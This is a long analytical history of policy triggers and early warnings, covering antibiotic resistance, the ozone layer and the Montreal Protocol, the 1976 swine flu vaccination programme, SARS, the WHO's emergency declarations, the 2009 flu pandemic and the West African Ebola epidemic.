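Resistance can grow much faster in a single hospital than global deaths from it do. If attributable deaths rise from 1.14 million in 2021 to 1.91 million in 2050, they double about every 39 years, and the yearly toll rises by less than a fifth during a ten-year delay. In Barber's hospital, the ratio of resistant to susceptible strains doubled in about seven months, which at that rate would mean seventeen doublings in ten years. The global total grows slowly because it combines many fast local increases with others that have levelled off or reversed, so a minister who looks only at the total sees no particular year in which action is urgent.

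Antibiotic resistance also rarely produces an event that makes action seem urgent. A patient with a resistant infection often has another serious illness, and the death certificate may record pneumonia or sepsis. The clusters of infant deaths in Britain were an exception, and they led the government to act within months, after years of bacteriological evidence had failed to do so. American legislators faced no such event and could keep asking for more proof. Sweden's ban is the best evidence against relying too much on this explanation. Farmers there wanted a change, so the government did not have to overcome opposition from the group that would bear most of the cost.

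A trigger also needs a measurable quantity. The ozone treaty could limit the output of a small family of chemicals from a few manufacturers. Resistance involves hundreds of combinations of drug and microbe, each with its own doubling time and tolerable level, and a new plasmid can suddenly invalidate the calculation. Governments also cannot simply cap antibiotic use, because many people in poor countries die for lack of antibiotics. A target for reducing deaths from resistance avoids that problem, since vaccines and clean water also help to meet it. But deaths make a poor trigger, because the estimate for 2021 was not published until 2024.

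Triggers have worked where somebody measures use in detail. Denmark records veterinary prescriptions for each farm, and in 2010 it set limits for pig farms at roughly twice average use. A farmer who exceeds the limit receives a "yellow card", an order to cut use within nine months or face closer supervision and fees. Antibiotic use in Danish pigs fell by about a quarter in roughly two years, partly because many farmers cut back before receiving a card.

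## Ozone depletion from 1974 to 2026, from a theory to a treaty that could be tightened

Denmark could cap antibiotic use on pig farms because it counted prescriptions. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were even easier to count, since a small number of chemical companies made them and recorded their output. The damage to the ozone layer was much harder to measure. The United States and a few other countries first restricted CFCs in the late 1970s based on a theory, and interest faded as the predicted harm shrank. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty, which they then tightened several times.

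### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, ten to fifty kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts and damage crops. Chemists developed CFCs in the 1920s to replace refrigerants that could burn or poison people. By the mid-1970s manufacturers also used them in spray cans and foams and to clean electronic parts, according to *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2025), a history by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), which reports on UN negotiations.

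CFCs are safe to handle because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom is unchanged after it destroys ozone, so it can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. It spends most of that time bound in compounds such as hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Any forecast of ozone loss therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is free.

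CFC-11, common in foams and spray cans, stays in the air for about 50 years on average, and CFC-12, the main refrigerant, for about 100. If factories and products emit E tonnes a year, the air contains C tonnes and the average lifetime is τ years, then the amount in the air changes at the rate

dC/dt = E − C/τ.

The amount of a CFC in the air, C, stops rising only when annual emissions fall to C/τ, where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime in years. If annual emissions, E, have long been growing at a rate g, C is about E/(g + 1/τ), so holding it steady means cutting emissions to 1/(1 + gτ) of their current level. If emissions have been doubling every six years (g ≈ 0.116), the necessary cut is about 85% for CFC-11 and 92% for CFC-12. Even if emissions stopped completely, half of the CFC-12 would still be in the air 69 years later, so a government that waits for visible damage before acting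 has to live with that damage for most of a century.

Production did grow at about that speed. According to producers' records, the combined output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose from about 40,000 tonnes in 1950 to 150,000 in 1960 and 810,000 in 1974, doubling about every five and a half years.

### A theory and a ban on spray cans

In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFC-11 in the air over the Atlantic, using a detector he had invented. The amounts suggested that almost all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. He saw the gas as a useful way to track winds and wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard.

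F. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements and wondered where the gas would go. He and his colleague Mario Molina published the answer in *Nature* in June 1974. They calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years, that their concentration would reach 10 to 30 times its existing level, and that they would release enough chlorine to destroy a significant amount of ozone. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, so the early warning was based on a chemical mechanism and data on CFC production.

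Later that year, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress that it would stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. DuPont did not specify what evidence would count, so its precommitment had no usable trigger.

American officials moved faster than they had on antibiotics in animal feed. A federal task force concluded in 1975 that restrictions would be necessary unless a review by the National Academy of Sciences removed the cause for concern. The academy's 1976 report broadly supported the theory. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate substances that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger health. In 1978, by contrast, a House committee asked for more research before the FDA could restrict penicillin in feed.

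The EPA and the FDA banned nearly all CFC spray cans in 1978, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans. The American and Scandinavian bans came about seven years before the discovery of the ozone hole, although IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* presents them as reactions to it. The European Community did less, telling members in 1980 to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30% from its 1976 level. It also capped production capacity, but factories were running so far below capacity that production could still grow considerably.

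Spray cans were a convenient place to start. They accounted for about half of American CFC use, other propellants were cheap, and many shoppers had already switched. If the theory had turned out to be wrong, acting on it would have cost little.

### Forecasts fall and production recovers

The academy published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant. The central figure was about 7% in 1976 and rose to more than 16% in 1979. It then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984.

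Most of these changes came from chemists remeasuring reaction rates in the laboratory. A revised rate for one reaction could change how much free chlorine the models predicted, and so change the forecast. The estimate had more than doubled in three years and then fallen by over three-quarters in five, which was evidence that the models were unreliable. Many officials and executives took the fall to mean that the danger was shrinking. All of the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turned out to matter most over Antarctica.

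The pressure to act eased. In 1980 the EPA announced plans to restrict the remaining uses of CFCs, but the next administration shelved the plans, and at about the same time DuPont stopped looking for substitutes. The academy's 1984 figures made the spray-can bans look almost unnecessary. Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by about a quarter between 1974 and 1982, then grew by around 6% a year as sales of car air-conditioners and foam rose, and was back at its 1974 level by 1987.

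A lawsuit kept CFCs on the federal agenda. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, the campaign group that later failed to force the FDA to act on antibiotics in animal feed, sued the EPA for not regulating CFCs. The settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to propose new rules.

### The hole over Halley

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since the 1950s, originally to improve weather forecasting. Jonathan Shanklin joined the Survey in 1977, aged 24, and one of his first tasks was to clear a backlog of handwritten readings, which happened to cover the decade when the ozone began to thin.

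*The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by Britain's research funding agency, UKRI, describes how Shanklin prepared a display for an open day. Newspapers were reporting concerns about spray cans and Concorde, and he meant to reassure visitors by showing that ozone levels had not changed. He found that the spring readings had fallen, although the annual averages had not changed. By 1984 the October ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Shanklin, Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner published the finding in *Nature* in May 1985 and linked the thinning to CFCs.

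Nobody had been looking for ozone loss over Antarctica. Theory predicted it in the upper stratosphere, far from the poles, and researchers avoided Antarctic spring data because they varied so much with the weather. At the Japanese station Syowa, Shigeru Chubachi recorded very low ozone values in the spring of 1982 and presented them in 1984, but he had no long record to compare them with and attracted little notice. In the early 1980s the British Antarctic Survey, looking for savings, considered ending its ozone measurements at Halley because nothing seemed to be changing.

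### What happened to NASA's satellite data

NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978. According to a popular story, it recorded the ozone hole first, but NASA's software discarded the readings as impossibly low. If the story is true, NASA deleted an early warning from its own satellite.

Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on the data at NASA, have given a different account. The software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect, since nobody had seen such low values before, but it kept them. (A layer of 100 units of ozone would be a millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.) In 1984 the team noticed a large cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They checked these against the American ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal value of around 300. The ground reading, which later proved to be wrong, made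 the satellite look faulty for a time. The team eventually decided that the low values were real and submitted a summary for a conference held in August 1985, three months after the British paper came out.

*How the World Mobilized to Shrink the Hole in the Ozone Layer* (Kuthunur, 2025) recounts that Bhartia's map at that meeting was the first to show the size of the hole. NASA scientists published a full analysis in 1986. They could trace the hole back through earlier years only because nobody had discarded the readings.

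So the popular claim is false, although the warning flags and the faulty check did delay NASA. Poor communication may have caused more delay. In 1983 Shanklin wrote to a Californian centre that analysed satellite ozone data, asking whether it had also found low values, and got no reply.

### What scientists knew when the treaty was signed

Researchers argued for two years about what had caused the hole, though UKRI's account is that they quickly agreed CFCs were responsible. Some thought changing winds were carrying ozone-poor air upwards over the pole. Others blamed nitrogen compounds formed at a peak of solar activity.

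Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the explanation that scientists came to accept. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the temperature falls below −78°C. Clouds form in the stratosphere, and on their surfaces hydrogen chloride reacts with chlorine nitrate to release chlorine gas. The first spring sunlight splits this gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone and form chlorine monoxide (ClO). Pairs of ClO molecules then react to free the chlorine again, without needing loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce under a low sun. Almost all the chlorine that modelers had treated as harmless is released at once.

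Solomon led an expedition in 1986 that found unusually high levels of reactive chlorine, but it did not settle what was causing the ozone hole. In August and September 1987, scientists flew research aircraft from southern Chile into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose. Delegates adopted the treaty in Montreal on 16 September, while the flights were still going on. The scientists announced their first results two weeks later.

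Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the ozone hole out of their discussions because nobody could yet explain it. They relied instead on the older theory. By then modellers agreed that it predicted substantial ozone losses if CFC output kept growing, and measurements showed that the amount of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in the air had nearly doubled between 1975 and 1985.

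### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty grew out of the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed countries to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Negotiators had failed to agree on controls because each side wanted the other to adopt the measures it already had in place. The Americans and Scandinavians wanted a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. Both sides agreed to keep negotiating and to aim for binding rules in 1987.

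The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer required industrialised countries to freeze production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. It also required them to freeze halons, a group of fire-extinguishing chemicals, from 1992. The limits applied to totals weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, so a country could cut whichever uses were cheapest to replace. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

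Expert panels had to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology in 1990 and at least every four years after that. The parties could then change the limits. To add a new chemical, they had to pass an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. To make steeper or faster cuts in chemicals already on the list, they could pass an adjustment, which binds every party and takes effect six months after formal notice, without any parliament having to approve it. Under the original rules, if consensus failed, two-thirds of the parties could pass an adjustment as long as they accounted for at least half of consumption.

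The parties have never needed to vote. IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that a vote in 2026 on a committee's membership would have been the first under the Protocol, but the parties reached consensus on that too. The voting rule may still have helped, because a country that blocked consensus knew it could be outvoted.

The treaty also made it costly to stay outside. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, and later had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. As membership grew, a country that refused to join would lose both its suppliers and its customers.

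Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each obligation, and could meanwhile increase their CFC use to 0.3 kg per person a year. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so their combined allowance would have been around 570,000 tonnes a year, or 70% of the recorded world output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1987. Neither country had signed the treaty, and both wanted help with the cost of switching.

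At their London meeting in 1990, the parties therefore created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. The Fund has since supported over 10,000 projects worth more than $4.2 billion.

### London and Copenhagen tighten the limits

The treaty's original 50% cut in CFCs would have slowed the rise in atmospheric chlorine but not stopped it. Output had stopped growing for several years after 1974, which brought concentrations closer to the level at which natural breakdown would balance emissions. Even so, holding concentrations of the two main CFCs steady would have taken a cut of roughly 70% to 80%.

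In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had thinned by 1.7% to 3% over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere since 1969. It also confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Three US senators had just reminded DuPont of its promise from the 1970s, and the company's chairman had replied that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Ten days after the panel's announcement, DuPont said it would phase out CFC production.

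The parties used the adjustment procedure at their second meeting, in London, and again two years later in Copenhagen. The limits on CFCs in industrialised countries changed as follows.

| Agreement | Cuts from 1986 levels |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997, 100% from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994, 100% from 1996 |

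Within five years, the parties had replaced a plan to halve production by the end of the century with a plan to end it by 1996. They added ten more CFCs and two solvents in London, and in Copenhagen they added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), weaker ozone-depleting gases that many firms were using as substitutes. These additions required amendments, which had to be ratified. The London adjustments took effect after eight months, in March 1991, but the London amendment did not take effect until August 1992.

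Developing countries, which had a later schedule, froze CFC use in 1999, halved it by 2005 and ended it by 2010, according to the Multilateral Fund.

### Why the treaty succeeded

Some now propose copying the treaty for AI, and anyone who tries needs to know why it worked. Shanklin credits the discovery of the hole, because politicians could look at a picture of it and its link with cancer made it a public health issue. A 2015 analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, cited by UKRI, estimated that the Protocol would have come five to ten years later without the discovery.

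That estimate is hard to reconcile with the dates. Governments had set the 1987 target before the hole was public, and the lawsuit that led to the EPA's deadline for deciding on new rules had also been filed by then. The hole probably did win support for larger first cuts. Its clearest effect came after September 1987, when the aircraft results and the 1988 panel turned the hole from a disputed puzzle into proof of harm, and governments replaced the 50% target with a full phase-out.

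Precaution explains more of the original agreement. Delegates accepted a 50% cut when the only confirmed theory predicted modest ozone losses if emissions stayed constant and large ones if they grew. But the cut also made sense in ordinary economic terms. EPA estimates from the time, cited by the economist Scott Barrett, put the Protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from cancer deaths avoided over many decades. If the rule is to act when the probability of harm exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit, a 0.6% chance would have been enough. The benefits depend heavily on how one values lives saved decades later, but even if the EPA overstated them a hundredfold, the threshold would be about 60%.

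Shanklin also thinks it helped that alternatives to CFCs were already available, and IISD goes further and argues that the Protocol could not have worked without them. Alternatives did exist for spray cans, but the main replacement for refrigerators and car air-conditioners did not reach the market until about 1990. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in around five years if regulation made them worth selling. For these uses, then, the treaty and the substitutes depended on each other, because the treaty created the market for them. Electronics firms, which had called one CFC solvent indispensable, found that they could often clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

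Some historians emphasise the producers' interests. American companies had lost their spray-can market in 1978 while European rivals kept theirs, so the American companies preferred a global limit to another national one. A cap on a cheap, ageing product also suited firms that expected to sell more expensive, patented replacements. DuPont supported international limits in 1986 but resisted a phase-out until March 1988, six months after the signing, so its commercial interests cannot explain much beyond its support for modest limits. Those interests probably made the later tightening easier, since a firm that has invested in substitutes gains when governments ban the original.

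IISD credits American pressure with pushing Japan and the European Commission towards an agreement. Congress was considering trade restrictions against countries that refused.

### A world without the treaty

In 2009 NASA scientists simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, two-thirds of its ozone was gone. By Kuthunur's account, the simulated ozone hole covered essentially the whole globe by mid-century, and the sun at noon on a clear summer day in New York caused sunburn in ten minutes. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and stronger ultraviolet light stunts the plants that absorb carbon dioxide. A later study funded by UKRI estimated that these effects would have added 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century, including 0.8°C from the damage to plants.

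These simulations compare the treaty with a world in which governments never respond. Governments would surely have reacted to a growing hole at some point, so a delay is a more realistic alternative. By simple arithmetic, ten more years of CFC-11 and CFC-12 production at the 1987 rate would have added about eight million tonnes, and roughly half of it would still have been in the air fifty years later.

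In 1996 a Dutch-led team under Harry Slaper modelled the effect of the first treaty separately from that of the later tightening. The team estimated that skin cancer rates would roughly quadruple by 2100 with no controls and double under the original 1987 limits. Under the Copenhagen limits, rates would peak at about 10% above normal around the middle of this century. By these estimates, the 1987 limits alone would have prevented about two-thirds of the extra cancer in 2100, and the later tightening should prevent most of the rest.

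### The illicit CFC-11 of the 2010s

After 2010 no country reported more than trace production of CFC-11, and scientists expected its concentration to fall steadily. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, reported that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, only about 0.2% of the CFC-11 in the air, which helps to explain why the rise took years to notice.

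Montzka's team judged that the sudden increase was more likely to come from new production, probably in eastern Asia, than from old equipment. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* describes how CFCs made decades ago still leak from the products that contain them. Nobody knows exactly how much remains, but the leaks should decline as old products disappear. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese foam factories openly using CFC-11. In 2019 researchers with monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

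The Chinese authorities cracked down, and global emissions returned to about their earlier level by 2019. Detecting the cheating had taken roughly six years, and stopping it took one or two. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production would have delayed the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years. If total emissions had stayed at their raised level of 67,000 tonnes a year, the delay would have been well over a decade.

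The Protocol relies on countries to report their own production, and in this case the reports were wrong. Scientists found the error by measuring the air, but monitoring stations cover only some regions, and nobody has firmly located the rest of the increase. In *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020) also noted unexpected emissions of several other controlled gases and urged governments to close the gaps. Parties have since discussed new monitoring sites. In November 2025 they barred North Korea from trade in HCFCs, the first time they had suspended a member's trading rights.

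### Recovery by late 2026

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to current policies. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

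The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization, or WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. Chlorine and bromine levels are a steadier measure of progress. In the Antarctic stratosphere, they have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

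The WMO has warned that scientists are losing the ability to track the rest of the recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

The Protocol's old exemption for feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, has also become a problem. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% of this material escaped. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. In 2025, parties postponed a decision on feedstocks. Nitrous oxide, another gas that depletes ozone, remains outside the treaty, and in July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a request for the expert panels to study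 it.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many CFCs and HCFCs, do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so countries agreed to phase them down in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Because HFCs were a new group of chemicals, each country had to ratify the amendment. By July 2026, 173 parties had done so, compared with 197 for every earlier amendment.

Developing countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030 and reduce HFCs at the same time. In May 2026 the treaty's experts estimated that this would require $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029. Several donors replied that the previous round, a record $965 million, had been more than countries needed. In November the parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

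## Swine flu, SARS and Ebola from 1976 to 2019, with alarms raised too early and too late

American health officials had about six weeks in early 1976 to decide how to respond to a new influenza virus, whereas the parties to the ozone treaty could tighten its limits over several years as evidence arrived. Sencer and Millar (2006), who ran the response, explain in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that time was short because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the next season's supply. Farmers usually slaughtered the roosters at that point, and once they did, production could not restart for several months.

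### Fort Dix and the plan to vaccinate everyone

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey, caught respiratory infections, and one died after an overnight march. Most of those with flu had that winter's ordinary strain, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four recruits, including the one who had died. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 had any immunity to swine flu.

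*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study commissioned by the next health secretary, describes what officials knew a month later. Laboratories had confirmed 13 cases, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. Nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else in the world.

The experts relied on theory where they lacked evidence. Pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so many expected another by the end of the decade. They also assumed that a markedly new strain would always cause one. When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these odds and agreed only that a pandemic was possible. Russell Alexander, an epidemiologist, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the committee never properly debated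 the idea.

In a memo to his superiors, David Sencer, the CDC's director, then recommended vaccinating the whole population. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the programme, and Congress provided $135 million.

The cost-benefit rule makes the 1976 swine flu vaccination program look less reckless than its later reputation suggests. The government estimated that the 1968 pandemic cost the economy $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million made sense as long as the probability of a pandemic was above roughly 4% to 7%, which is within the range the advisers had in mind. But this calculation counts only money and assumes that the vaccine would do no harm.

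The programme soon fell behind schedule. Trials showed that one dose did not protect children, and manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for side effects. Congress passed the necessary law only in August, after a mysterious pneumonia killed veterans who had attended a convention in Philadelphia. The pneumonia was Legionnaires' disease, which is unrelated to flu. As with the infant deaths in Middlesbrough, a disaster with little connection to the threat prompted action.

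Vaccination began on 1 October, and over 40 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The CDC had set up an unusually thorough system for finding side effects. By mid-December it had received 107 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare paralysis in which the immune system attacks the nerves, and six of these patients had died. With no swine flu in circulation, even a small risk was hard to justify, so officials suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would mean 400 to 450 cases in all. The government later paid $83 million to people who claimed the vaccine had injured them.

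### Neustadt and Fineberg's diagnosis

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the government was right to respond but had committed itself too early by "deciding more than had to be decided". The egg supply set a deadline only for manufacturing, so officials could have waited until the vaccine was ready, months later, to decide whether to inject anyone. Sencer put both decisions into one memo with a two-week deadline, which spared him from having to win a second argument with the budget office or the White House in an election year.

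The plan also had no set points for review. Congress's auditors recommended these in 1977, and Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered the programme three times. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg judged that the first two reviews, in June and July, achieved little because nobody had written down the plan's assumptions. These included that one dose per person would be enough, that no new liability law would be needed, and that vaccination would take three months. Several of these assumptions had failed by August. In Britain, researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. But the only uncertainty Ford had mentioned in March was whether a pandemic would come, and his advisers kept telling him that it still might.

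Neustadt and Fineberg would have asked the experts at the start what evidence would change their minds, and what they would then conclude. They also proposed an automatic trigger, under which the government would make the vaccine and prepare to use it, but start mass vaccination only after a second outbreak of a stated size.

Sencer and Millar reply that flu could have spread faster than anyone could organise vaccination. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the vaccine when massive outbreaks began. State officials who doubted the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months. Suppose the trigger for vaccinating was 500 cases. If cases then doubled every week, there would have been about 190,000 after two months, less than 0.1% of the population. If they doubled every three days, the virus would have spread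 across the country before vaccination finished. Nobody knew which was more likely, so waiting for the trigger would have been a gamble. Sending vaccine to the states beforehand would have improved the odds by shortening the delay.

Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But they concede that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves serious debate, and that Ford's personal involvement made the programme harder to stop.

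### How health workers contained SARS

Unlike the 1976 swine flu, SARS spread internationally. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting* (2011) recounts that health authorities in Guangdong, in southern China, told the national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia in November 2002, but the WHO received no official report until February 2003. Later that month, an infected doctor from Guangdong spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 other people, some of whom carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

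The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March 2003 and soon advised travellers to avoid the worst-affected places, although its rules gave it no clear authority to do so. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) had no vaccine or proven treatment, so health workers isolated patients, traced and quarantined their contacts, and wore better protective equipment in hospitals, where much of the spread took place. On 5 July the WHO announced that health workers had broken the last known chain of transmission. About 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

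These old-fashioned measures worked because of how SARS spreads. Without controls, each patient infected about three others, so health workers had to prevent more than two-thirds of infections to make the epidemic shrink. Patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when most were already in hospital. In 2004 a team led by Christophe Fraser estimated that less than 11% of transmission happened before symptoms appeared. Isolating people soon after they fell ill could therefore prevent most infections, which was not true of COVID-19. This allowed the response to SARS to succeed even after a delay of about four months.

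### The 2005 rules and the PHEIC

Under the WHO's 1969 regulations, governments had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They also had a reason to stay silent about other diseases, because foreign countries might stop buying their goods or admitting their citizens. SARS showed how much harm that silence could do, and in May 2005 the WHO's members adopted new International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007.

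A government must now notify the WHO of an outbreak within 24 hours if it judges that at least two of these criteria are met: the effect on public health is serious, the outbreak is unusual or unexpected, there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. It must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and any new type of human flu. The WHO can also follow up rumours and press reports, so a government gains less by hiding an outbreak.

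The regulations also created the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm that only the WHO's director-general can declare. The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The director-general first consults an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The affected country can give its views but cannot veto the declaration. According to *Study on major legal issues and solutions in pandemic treaty negotiations*, the director-general can declare a PHEIC if the country has not agreed within 48 hours.

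The criteria for declaring a PHEIC contain no number of cases or deaths, and a declaration does not start any particular response, so a PHEIC is not a trigger in the strict sense. A declaration allows the director-general to issue recommendations, which governments may ignore, and it releases no money by itself.

### The 2009 pandemic and the charge of overreaction

The WHO declared its first public health emergency of international concern on 25 April 2009, soon after laboratories identified a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June it declared a pandemic, using a separate six-step scale for flu. The trigger for the top step was sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions, however severe the disease was. Several governments had signed contracts to buy vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration committed them to large purchases based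 only on how widely the virus had spread. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than six million people.

Most patients had a mild illness. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, complained that the WHO had quietly dropped severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. Other critics pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had links with vaccine manufacturers, and that it had kept the names of its Emergency Committee members secret.

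The WHO asked an independent committee to review its conduct, and Harvey Fineberg, who had written the swine flu study with Neustadt, chaired it. In its 2011 report, the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it accepted that the WHO had lacked a good way to measure severity, that the six steps were confusing, and that secrecy about the advisers had increased suspicion. It also warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic, and proposed a $100 million emergency fund and a reserve of health workers.

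The charge of overreaction was partly fair. Laboratories confirmed about 18,000 deaths, but they tested only a fraction of patients, and in 2012 an American-led team estimated the toll at 150,000 to 575,000. The WHO estimates that seasonal flu kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year, though the victims in 2009 were much younger. The pandemic was real but milder than officials had feared. Governments had repeated the mistake of 1976 by tying a costly response to a signal that did not measure severity.

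### Ebola in West Africa

In 2014 the WHO raised the alarm too late. The first known patient in the West African Ebola epidemic, an 18-month-old boy in southern Guinea, fell ill on 26 December 2013, according to *Learning from Ebola Virus*. Local officials suspected cholera or Lassa fever, which are common there. Guinea asked for help on 13 March 2014, and a laboratory in Lyon identified Ebola eight days later, almost three months after the boy fell ill.

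| Date in 2014 | Reported cases | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 111 (suspected) | 79 |
| 30 June | 759 | 467 |
| 4 August | 1,711 | 932 |
| Mid-October | 8,997 | 4,493 |

The WHO's decision took far longer. Honigsbaum (2017), in *Between Securitisation and Neglect*, reconstructed it from internal emails and interviews. Officials in Geneva already feared in March that the virus would spread to Sierra Leone and Liberia. But the numbers then improved, with Guinea reporting fewer than 50 new cases a week in May and Liberia, at the end of that month, having reported none since 9 April. An international team of experts withdrew in mid-May, although the usual practice was to wait 42 days after the last case.

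The improvement was probably an illusion. The counts came from treatment centres, and many sick people seem to have stayed away from them because of rumours that foreign medical teams were stealing blood or bringing the disease. Cases surged in June, when the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) called the epidemic out of control, and by the last week of July the three countries were reporting over 250 cases a week. Margaret Chan, the director-general, declared a PHEIC on 8 August.

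Total cases more than doubled between the end of June and early August, when Chan declared the emergency. It is uncertain how much declaring it at the end of June would have helped, because the total grew fivefold in the two months after her declaration, while governments were still sending staff and building treatment centres. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in declaring the emergency. It also blamed WHO member states, most of which had not built the surveillance systems that the 2005 regulations required. The panel thought the world would have been far better placed if governments had adopted the Fineberg committee's recommendations. A separate UN panel called the epidemic a preventable tragedy, according to *Epidemic Failure*.

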